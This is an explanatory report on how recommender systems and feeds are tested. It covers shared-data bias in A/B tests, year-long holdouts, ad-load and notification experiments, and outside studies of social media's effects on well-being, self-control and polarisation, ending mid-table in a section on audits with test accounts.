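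In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, A/B tests overstated the rate at which people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of almost ten in the worst cases. Often one algorithm gained much more from the shared data than the other, which biased the comparison between them.

Shared data can even make the worse system win. Suppose viewers finish documentary A 60% of the time and documentary B 50% of the time, but by chance the first viewer of A gives up and the first viewer of B finishes. A "greedy" recommender, which always shows whatever has the best record so far, will now show B forever. A second recommender occasionally picks at random, which reveals that A is better. If the two share a log, the greedy one also switches to A, without making any random picks itself. It therefore scores higher in the test, and the company launches it to everybody. After that, no recommender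 picks at random, so when another good documentary gets an unlucky start, nothing corrects its record.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this reversal happens when the greedy algorithm is tested against several standard rivals. The greedy algorithm's losses grow in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stay below a fixed limit when data is shared. A feed that keeps offering people the same few things could therefore pass a test partly because it learns about new items from the other group's users. The test still picks the right winner when the worse algorithm's fault is that it explores too much.

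*Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) analyses real A/B tests on sellers' items, rather than on shoppers, and finds that feedback loops can lead to incorrect conclusions about a change.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) compared this remedy with several alternatives in a simulation. The simulated platform ranked long and short videos by a weighted sum of how likely people were to finish them and how long they were expected to watch. Each test compared two settings of the weights. Si knew the true effect of a full launch, and so could measure each method's error.

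The table gives the average error in the estimated change in the share of short videos. The last column comes from tests in which both groups had the same settings, so 5% of those tests should have shown a difference by chance.

| Training during the test | Error, 50% treated | Error, 20% treated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 points | 1.7 points | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 points | 1.3 points | 6% |
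| Separate data | 0.3 points | 1.9 points | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 45% |

Training each version only on its own group's data worked well on average when the groups were equal in size. When only 20% of users were treated, the new version had too little data to learn from, and the error was as large as with shared data. The false alarms arose because the models learned from different users and diverged, while the usual significance test accounts only for differences between users. Brennan and colleagues add that losing data may hurt one algorithm more than the other, which would bias the comparison again.

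Si proposes the weighted method in the last row. Both models learn from all the data, but each gives more weight to the videos that its version tends to show. Suppose that in an evenly split test, 60% of the recommendations of long videos came from the new version. Each record of a long video then counts as 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 records, for the new model and 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, for the old one. The operator has to train both models, plus a third to estimate the probability that a recommendation came from each version. The false-alarm rate for this metric was still nine times what it should have been. For watch time and finishing rates, it was about 10%.

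Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tested a compromise between shared and separate training data in live advertising auctions at the Korean company Dable. Their filter keeps a record from the other group only if the two models would have made similar choices. They first trained a clean reference model while it handled all the traffic, and its advertisements had a click rate of 1.19%. The rate was 3.13% for the model trained on shared data and 2.58% for the one trained on separate data. Two filtered versions came closer to the reference, at 1.97% and 0.79%. The final comparison lasted three days and covered one advertiser, and most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the results are only weak evidence that the filter works.

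Clustered assignment keeps the data together and puts similar users in the same group, for example by assigning whole countries. Little data then leaks between the groups, provided people in different clusters watch different things. In Brennan and colleagues' main simulations, this reduced the bias less than the other designs did, but it didn't leave the models short of data. The results are less precise, because a test that assigns 60 countries makes only 60 random draws, however many millions of people live in them. The formula for rare harms also no longer applies, because it assumes that users are independent.

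An operator can also divide the creators, so that each group of viewers sees posts only from its own group of creators. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured the effect of this division without testing a new version. Viewers limited to 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known posts than viewers who could see 70% of creators, and they finished 19.0% fewer stories. In a group with only 2% of viewers and creators, the losses were 29.8% and 41.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

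In a real test both groups would lose this viewing time, so most of the loss would cancel out when the groups were compared, but the result would apply to a service with less to watch than the real one. Shen and colleagues calculate that to keep the loss within 5%, each group would need to contain 47% of all viewers and creators. The company could then run only one such test at a time.

Giving the new version to a larger share of users brings the test closer to a full launch. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage in which half of users have each version, and checking whether the effect grows as the share increases. Li and colleagues describe another warning sign. If the service as a whole gets worse as more people receive the version that seems better, that version is probably the worse one.

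In the satisfaction example, if each version has half the users, satisfaction might fall to 65.5 among treated users and 68 among control users. The measured loss would rise from 1 point to 2.5. A team that had kept the earlier figures would also notice that the control group used to score 70, which puts the treated group's loss at 4.5 points. That is still well short of the full eight points, and the operator has lowered satisfaction in both groups to learn it.

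## Long-running experiments inside companies

Even a test that gives half of all users the new version usually ends after a few weeks. To see what a change does over months, an operator has to keep the same people on the same version for that long. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that many platforms keep holdout groups, some for years, but rarely publish the results. The best-documented long experiments concern advertisements and notifications, which people may put up with for weeks before they change how they use a service.

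### How Google measured what users had learned

Google earns money when people click the ads on its search pages. People who keep seeing useless ads learn to ignore them, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. People click more readily after seeing useful ads.

A long test alone can't measure this learning. By the third month, the difference between the groups combines the immediate effect of showing different advertisements with the effect of habits people have formed since. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the season and other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on search advertising at Google, found it basically impossible to remove these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015).

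After the test, they gave both groups the same version and kept measuring. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of advertisements clicked | Group that had extra advertisements | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Last week of the test | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Next week, with the same version for both | 3.3% | 3.5% |

In the second row both groups see the same advertisements, so the remaining gap of 0.2 points must come from what the treated group learned during the test. The other 0.3 points were roughly the immediate effect of the extra advertisements.

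This method gives no answer until the test is over, which can take months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day they drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally got the old version, and gave them the new version for that day only. They compared these users with those who had been on the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same version that day, so any difference was due to their past experience. This let the researchers track the learning while the test was still running.

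The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each change, people's willingness to click shifted towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, along a roughly exponential curve. If half of this shift took 30 days, a two-week test would detect 28% of it by its last day, and a 90-day test 88%.

The quality of the advertisements drove the learning. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper behind this work, measures quality by how relevant an advertisement is and how good a page it leads to. In response to the results, Google changed the auction that selects advertisements in 2011 to take account of their long-term effect on users, and over two years it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business,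 and add that short tests might well have supported showing more advertisements.

Google assigned cookies rather than people to the groups. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser, and many people delete theirs, so the cookies that last for months may belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because it would be odd for ad quality to predict such a bias. Other companies, including LinkedIn, have also looked for slow effects. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to follow how members' behaviour changes over time.

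Google had a commercial reason to look for ads blindness and fix it, because users who ignore ads bring in less money. Its example is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do about a slow effect that harmed users and raised revenue.

### Twenty-one months of radio advertisements

Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many advertisements it played to almost 35 million listeners. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine treatment groups, each with 1% of listeners, and a control group with 10%. The groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements in each break. The planned number of advertisements ranged from three to twelve an hour, but the top group heard a little more than twice as many as the bottom one, partly because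 Pandora sometimes had no suitable advertisement to play.

Listeners who got more advertisements listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and more of them had stopped listening by the final month. Over the whole period, listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Goli and colleagues suggest that the effect was delayed because people need time to notice slightly longer or more frequent breaks, and because listening to the radio is a habit that weakens gradually.

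A later Pandora experiment ran for 18 months with more than seven million users. Listening took more than a year to settle at its new level, while subscriptions to the paid version settled in under six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*. A six-month test of the same change could therefore have measured the effect on subscriptions accurately but not the effect on listening.

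Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of advertising from Pandora's ordinary records, without using the random assignment. These analyses suggested that more advertising would reduce subscriptions, but in the experiment it increased them because some listeners paid to avoid the ads.

Pandora's agreement with the researchers let them publish the scientific results but not discuss the implications for company policy. Outsiders therefore know how many listeners Pandora lost because of the extra advertisements, but not whether it changed anything as a result.

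### Fewer notifications

In a year-long test, Facebook sent some users only the few notifications it considered most relevant, such as those it predicted they would rate five out of five in a survey. At first these users visited less often. Facebook's data scientists suspected that satisfied users would eventually visit more, so they left the test running. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year these users were using Facebook more than those who got the usual number of notifications.

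This account comes from *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the data scientists but gives no figures for the early loss or the later gain. The blogger believed that Facebook had changed the product in response. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which a significant effect reversed as users got used to a change. Facebook's test may be an example of such a reversal, but nobody outside the company can check without the figures. A team that had to decide after two weeks would have had good reason to keep sending more notifications.

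Meta (2022) reports a different test at Instagram. An earlier model had sent notifications to people who were likely to tap them, including those who would have opened the app anyway. Its replacement estimated how much difference each notification would make. Instagram then sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. This suggests that many of Instagram's notifications interrupted people for no gain, even by the company's own measure, though it doesn't confirm the reversal at Facebook.

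### When waiting makes little difference

Slow effects are not always large. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run by academics outside Meta. In it, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for six weeks and then hid most advertisements from some of them. These users saw 82% fewer advertisements but spent only 6% more time on Facebook. The effect on engagement stayed about this small over 19 weeks.

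For another group, the extension replaced each advertisement with one that Facebook had picked for somebody else. These users clicked on them less and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on the site. In this experiment, the choice of advertisements mattered more than their number, which fits Google's finding about quality.

Facebook's users may react less than Pandora's because they can scroll past an advertisement in a second, whereas a radio advertisement holds up the music. Nineteen weeks is also much shorter than the year Pandora's listeners took to settle. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used Facebook on their phones still saw advertisements there.

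Facebook's records make the length of the test a less likely explanation, though. Since 2013 the company has shown almost no advertisements to a random group of users, whom it assigns to this holdout when they sign up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used the group in 2022, when it contained 0.5% of all users, for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people in the holdout. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an estimate from this experiment that implies about 0.9% less time for every 10% more advertising, which is similar to their own result.

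Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to measure what Facebook was worth to people. They asked 53,166 users in 13 countries whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in exchange for an amount between $5 and $100, or the local equivalent. Each offer had a 2% chance of being real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user who saw no advertisements wanted $31.95, and the median user who saw them wanted $31.04, a difference that chance could easily produce. The survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of $3.18.

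So advertisements reduced time spent without clearly reducing how much people valued the service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that time spent is probably a poor proxy for how advertising affects users. An operator that judged the harm by time spent would have overestimated it.

Most of the researchers were Meta employees at the time, and they surveyed only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so they missed anyone the advertisements had driven away for good. How much people value the service, like how often they return, also depends on how many of their friends use it.

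### A reminder to go to bed

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. The platform has over 400 million daily users, and a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on it. The company ran the campaign as an experiment, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

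The platform ranks videos by a personal score, much as other feeds do. For users in the treatment group, between one and five in the morning, it changed the score of every reminder video to

score = usual score + b

where b is a fixed amount that the platform kept secret. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear without guaranteeing it, and it stopped once the user had received one. At most, then, it changed one recommendation for somebody who gets about 400 a day.

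The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May, with 10% of users in the treatment group. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the controls.

| Treated users compared with controls | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | between +3.6% and +6.9% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no significant difference |

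The campaign increased late-night use, which it was meant to reduce. The averages include the many treated users who never saw a reminder. If the whole increase came from the 16% who saw one because of the campaign, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

Two checks suggest that the boost caused the increase. Among people who never opened the app in those hours during the experiment, treated and control users spent the same amount of time on it. The campaign also did not affect how long people watched live broadcasts, which come from a separate part of the app.

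### What the system may have learned

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from how people reacted to the reminders. Suppose the system has underestimated how much a user likes celebrities. It rarely shows her any, so it gets too little evidence to correct the estimate. Then the boost puts a famous actor in her feed at two in the morning, and she watches the whole video. The system revises its estimate and continues to show her more videos that suit her tastes after the campaign ends.

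They call this forced exploration. It resembles the random exploration that Jiang and colleagues recommend to counter runaway feedback loops, except that here it helped the system keep people awake.

The feed itself changed, as it should have if this account is right. Games, anime and sport took up a larger share of recommendations during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it, and books, cars and current affairs a smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already saw a lot of, as one would expect if the system had inferred related interests.

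But the shifts were tiny. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% to 2.06%, then fell to 2.04% after the campaign. These changes alone seem unlikely to have kept people watching. Some of them may also be due to the time of day, which the platform takes into account when it ranks videos. People who stay up later may therefore get a different mix even if the system has learned nothing new about them.

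Luo and colleagues also considered whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people played

The system controls how many videos it recommends, and the user decides which to play. People played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, and the increase had no significant link to celebrities. An advertisement should mainly make people keener to watch videos related to celebrities, so Luo and colleagues infer that the system had also got better at picking individual videos within each category.

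The same pattern would appear if the reminders had made people more willing to watch anything on the app. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule this out, but doubt it because people didn't watch more live broadcasts.

The last test groups users by how much celebrity content they had been getting before the campaign. The system should have learned most about users in the middle, whose interest it had detected but not yet measured well. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in two groups near the middle and hardly at all among users who already got the most. This matches the prediction, but none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant, so the test adds little evidence.

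The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, but weaker evidence that the recommender's learning caused the increase. The true increase may be larger than the measured one because the two groups shared training data.

Luo and colleagues do not report any decision by the platform. They suggest that companies could deliberately use such campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed, but admit that this conflicts with the purpose of a campaign for better sleep. They also leave open whether users ended up better or worse off. Someone who stayed up an hour later may have been tired the next day, while a night-shift worker on a break may just have found better videos.

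### Predicting a year from a fortnight

Companies can't wait a year before every launch, so they look for a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts a long-term outcome. Google built one from its studies of ads blindness. It fitted a model that used the quality of the advertisements, which it could measure at once, to predict how users' behaviour would change over months. It then used the predictions to judge new versions.

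Suppose an operator finds that, in past tests, each 1% rise in watch time over two weeks went with 0.5% more users still active a year later. A surrogate of this kind assumes that a new change will affect the outcome only through watch time. In general, though,

long-term effect = b × short-term effect + d

where b is the past relationship, here 0.5, and d is whatever the change does to the outcome by some other route. The operator's forecast leaves out d.

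If the operator improves its recommendations and watch time rises by 4%, the forecast of 2% more users may be about right, because the past rises also came from better recommendations. But suppose autoplay also raises watch time by 4%, while some users get tired of losing their evenings and leave, so that d is −3%. The two-week results don't distinguish this case from the first, so the forecast is still +2%, although the true effect is −1%.

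Google's researchers had a version of this problem. Their model could predict the effects of a fairly wide range of changes in which advertisements Google showed, but changes to the page's design were much harder to model. When Facebook cut notifications, visits fell at first because people got fewer reminders, so early visits would have been a misleading guide to visits a year later.

An operator can check a surrogate by occasionally letting a test run for a year, particularly when the test involves a new type of change. But long tests are scarce. Each data point in Google's model came from a separate study, usually with about three months of treatment, and several of the studies tested similar changes. Ten studies of nearly the same change give little more information than one, so a model can look accurate on them and fail on something new. An operator that wants to predict well-being also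 needs long studies that measured well-being, since data on visits can only produce a surrogate that predicts visits.

### Proposals for year-long holdouts

*Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms run holdouts of at least 12 months continuously, starting a new one each year. Users in the holdout would keep the design the platform had on the first day, while everyone else would get the year's changes. The only changes holdout users would also get are those meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as worsening eating disorders, without raising engagement or revenue.

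A long-running experiment would measure the combined effect of many small launches, which separate tests of each launch can miss. The platform would compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months. It would also survey both groups about good and bad experiences and track measures of harm or benefit, such as well-being. The platform would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check them every year. Moehring and colleagues also recommend including extra users from groups at risk, such as minors and the heaviest users.

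The Knight-Georgetown Institute aims to push companies towards what it calls long-term user value, meaning what people want when they think about it and look ahead. Its *Long-Term User Value* (2025) says the best evidence of this is what users say directly, through settings and controls. Surveys, or predictions based on them, can fill in for the many people who never change a setting. If many users regret their time on a platform or report losing self-control, the design is failing them.

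Moehring and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A long experiment needs money and staff for the whole period, and a change that improves results after a year may look like a failure in its first months, so continuing it is risky for a team. The company also has to maintain the old system properly. If it stops retraining the holdout's models, their recommendations get worse and the new version looks better than it is. A company could let this happen on purpose, which is one reason for the audit.

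The surveys also need many respondents. Moehring and colleagues want holdouts big enough to detect a change of one percentage point. If 20% of users regret their time on the service, the rule of thumb for test sizes gives 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01², or about 25,600 answers from each group. If 1% of people respond, the holdout must contain about 2.6 million users. The platform needs the same number of answers from any smaller group, such as minors, that it wants to examine separately.

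Even a well-run holdout has some of the same limitations as shorter tests. Creators adapt to the new version, which changes the holdout's feed too. Any harm common to both years' feeds cancels out in the comparison. Judging by Pandora's listeners, twelve months may also be too short to measure some effects. Moehring and colleagues expect that publishing the results would push companies to improve long-term value, but no one has yet tested this.

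### Longer measurements of the same things

Most of these experiments ran much longer than a standard A/B test but still measured use. Google counted clicks on advertisements, Pandora counted hours and subscriptions, and the short-video platform counted hours of viewing. Facebook came closer to measuring what was good for people by surveying their satisfaction in its notification test and, in its study of advertisements, measuring the price they put on a month's access. Meta's deactivation study, known from internal documents, is an exception because it looked at how people felt.

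Even if the sleep campaign had reduced late-night use, the platform wouldn't have known whether people went to bed or opened another app. Luo and colleagues recommend combining such experiments with surveys or measures of well-being. The company could have asked users in both groups how they had slept.

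## What outside researchers find with surveys, experiments and audits

Outside researchers can't change a platform's code and rarely see its logs, so they rely on its users. They pay people to leave a service or switch a setting, install software that copies what a feed contains, and ask people how they feel. This work is slow and expensive, and the volunteers are never quite typical, but it measures things that a launch dashboard usually doesn't, such as whether people wanted what they saw and whether they feel better without the service.

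Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If people's scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 SD to the 69th.

### What people say they want to see

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension copy the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for them. The extension hid these tweets while it worked. The researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed at the same time. They then mixed the two sets in random order and asked how each tweet made the reader feel, whether it was political, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive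 Content on Social Media*, report differences between the two sets, all of them statistically significant.

| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Political hostility expressed in the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
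| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

The published p-values imply a margin of error of about ±0.05 SD for the second-last figure and ±0.13 SD for the last. So people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall, but liked its political choices less.

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on Twitter. An operator that went by time spent would therefore have seen a clear success, although users were almost indifferent and disliked part of the result. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test for retention and people should return to what puts them in a good mood. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the data didn't support. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and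 more anxious.

The researchers also built a third feed from what people said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she didn't mind it and −1 if she didn't want it, and the feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier.

This ranking reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. For example, a Democrat who objects only to insults aimed at Democrats would still see insults aimed at Republicans. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A three-point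 scale produces many ties, so an operator could do this without overruling anyone's stated wishes.

The experiment drew on only twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could look for civil posts by opponents among far more tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they judged every tweet carefully instead of scrolling past most of them.

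The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm also affects the newest-first feed. People find accounts to follow through the ranked feed, and writers learn what kinds of tweets it promotes. On the other hand, the dislike someone feels after reading one tweet may fade within hours.

### A month without Facebook

Researchers can test whether a service makes people feel better or worse by paying some users to leave it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through advertisements that didn't mention the purpose of the study. They asked each person for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for the four weeks around the November 2018 elections. Of the 61% who named less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to leave and used the rest as a control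 group. More than 90% of the paid group stayed off Facebook, and fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey.

Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they used other social media less. An index of well-being that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25% to 40% of the benefit of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. Answers to daily text messages about mood also suggested an improvement, but that effect could have been due to chance.

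People who took the month off Facebook did 0.19 standard deviations worse on questions about recent news, because they didn't replace it with other news sources.

After the payments stopped, the treated group still used the Facebook app 11 minutes (22%) less per day. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% of them hadn't reactivated their accounts. About 80% said leaving had been good for them, but they still wanted a lot of money to do it again. The median user, after weighting to match Facebook's American users, asked for $100 to stay off Facebook for the first four weeks, and leaving reduced the amount people wanted for the next four weeks by at most 14%.

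Allcott and colleagues don't decide whether to judge Facebook by the payment people want for giving it up, which a company could cite, or by their mood, which a critic could cite. Mood is an imperfect measure because people may reasonably want things other than happiness, like knowing when a cousin has had a baby. Payment is imperfect too, because the amount people want for a month without Facebook varies a lot between studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median of about $31 in their experiment on advertisements.

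The study left out people who asked for $102 or more to stay off Facebook for a month. Some of them probably got the most from Facebook, and others may have been the least able to stop using it. The study can't show how a month off would have affected either group.

### Telling habit from lack of self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to separate the time people meant to spend on an app from the time they didn't, which can't be done from a log. They define addiction as a combination of habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and poor self-control, where she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance.

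In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, each independently of the other.

To measure habit, researchers spent three weeks paying people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. The people who were paid used the apps 56 minutes less a day during those three weeks, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If there were no habit, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

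To measure self-control, researchers gave people a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Limits took effect the next day, so people could restrict only their future use. Someone who always followed her plans would not need such a tool. Limits were optional, but 78% of the people offered the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Average use among everyone offered the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People would also give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

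The experiment also tested whether people could predict their own behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, an analysis plan published before they had results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) proposed to compare people's forecasts with their actual use. The control group underestimated its use in every survey, by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded people how much they had been using the apps. People foresaw that the payments would have lasting effects, but they hardly cut back in the three weeks between the announcement and the first payment, when starting early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn.

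The researchers fitted an economic model to all these results. They estimate that people would use the six apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because using the apps more today makes people want to use them more later. A rough calculation from the payment results illustrates this. A cut of 56 minutes was followed by cuts of 19 and 12. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, the later cuts would add up to about 92% of the original one. A lasting direct cut of 22 minutes would then grow to about 42, which is close to the model's estimate of 48.

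Participants varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their ideal phone use, about 42% wanted no change and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

People can use an app too much and still be better off having it. The brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans a net value of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

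The participants weren't typical of American adults, though the estimate of overuse rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the population. Their average age was 34, so the study is weak evidence about children. It also began in the first months of the pandemic. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and a setting buried in a menu would probably have less effect. The six apps include web browsers, and the experiment didn't vary how any feed ranked its content. It therefore can't show how much of the 48 minutes is due to recommendations rather than messages from friends, notifications or boredom.

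### Feeds and political attitudes

The largest outside experiments on feeds concern politics. They mostly measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

For three months around the American election of 2020, Meta gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a newest-first feed in place of the usual ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

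People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both services. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their views on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not change significantly. The margin of error for affective polarisation was only about 0.03 standard deviations.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises other experiments in the same project. One removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, and another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a measurable effect on polarisation.

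Meta's staff helped design all these studies. Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed as its observer, said Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", but he also called the work rigorous and carefully checked. Meta had promised not to block the researchers' findings, but if it had wanted to hide something, it could have influenced which questions they asked.

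Experiments on YouTube recommendations have also found small effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations meant to keep people within one point of view. They studied only short exposure, so their findings don't rule out an effect that builds up over years.

### Switching the algorithm on instead of off

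The participants in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed before it began, so the experiment measured the effect of losing the ranking, which may differ from the effect of first getting it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first one, which let researchers test the effects of turning ranking on and of turning it off without the company's help.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, and the rest the newest-first feed. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

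| Effect of the switch | Newest first to ranked | Ranked to newest first |
|---|---|---|
| People who started on the first feed | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 SD (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 SD, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low well-being | +0.03 SD, not significant | +0.01 SD, not significant |

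Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions towards conservative positions, for instance on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Opinions didn't move back when it was switched off, although three times as many people took part in that comparison.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts, and people who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear in their newest-first feeds after they switched back. To check this, the researchers compared the newest-first feeds of people who had and hadn't tried the ranking. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had tried it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5).

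If this explanation is right, an operator can't measure how its ranking has affected people by turning it off for a random group. If X had tried this, it would have seen the result in the right-hand column, a small loss of engagement and no change in opinions. To measure the effect, the company would need to compare new users who started with different feeds.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were older, better educated and keener on news. Correcting for these differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how they react to unfamiliar posts. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure. The result also comes from only one platform at one time. A shift towards one party's priorities isn't in itself a harm, but an engagement dashboard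 wouldn't have shown a shift in either direction.

Another independent experiment on X, by Piccardi and colleagues in 2025, did affect how people felt about the other party. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed. This is a narrower change than replacing the whole ranking, as Facebook's newest-first feed did. That feed changed several kinds of content at once, and the effects may have partly cancelled out.

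### Test accounts and donated feeds

An audit measures what a system shows people, but not how it affects them. The cheapest kind uses test accounts, which are programs that imitate users. A researcher might set up an account for an imaginary 14-year-old, have it watch every dieting video to the end and skip everything else, and record what appears next.

Researchers control everything an automated audit account does, so they can be confident that changes in its feed follow from its behaviour. But real people don't behave like these accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter's ranking made more visible, reports a common criticism that because algorithms reflect preferences learned from users, an automated audit that ignores how users behave can't establish that the algorithm itself amplifies something.

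A hypothetical example shows how much a test account's feed can differ from a real user's. Suppose a video app sets each topic's share of a user's daily feed to its share of their watch time the day before, and dieting starts at 10% of the feed. A test account watches dieting videos in full and a tenth of every other video. A real girl watches 60% of a typical dieting video and 40% of any other video.

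| Share of dieting videos in the feed | Test account | Real user |
|---|---|---|
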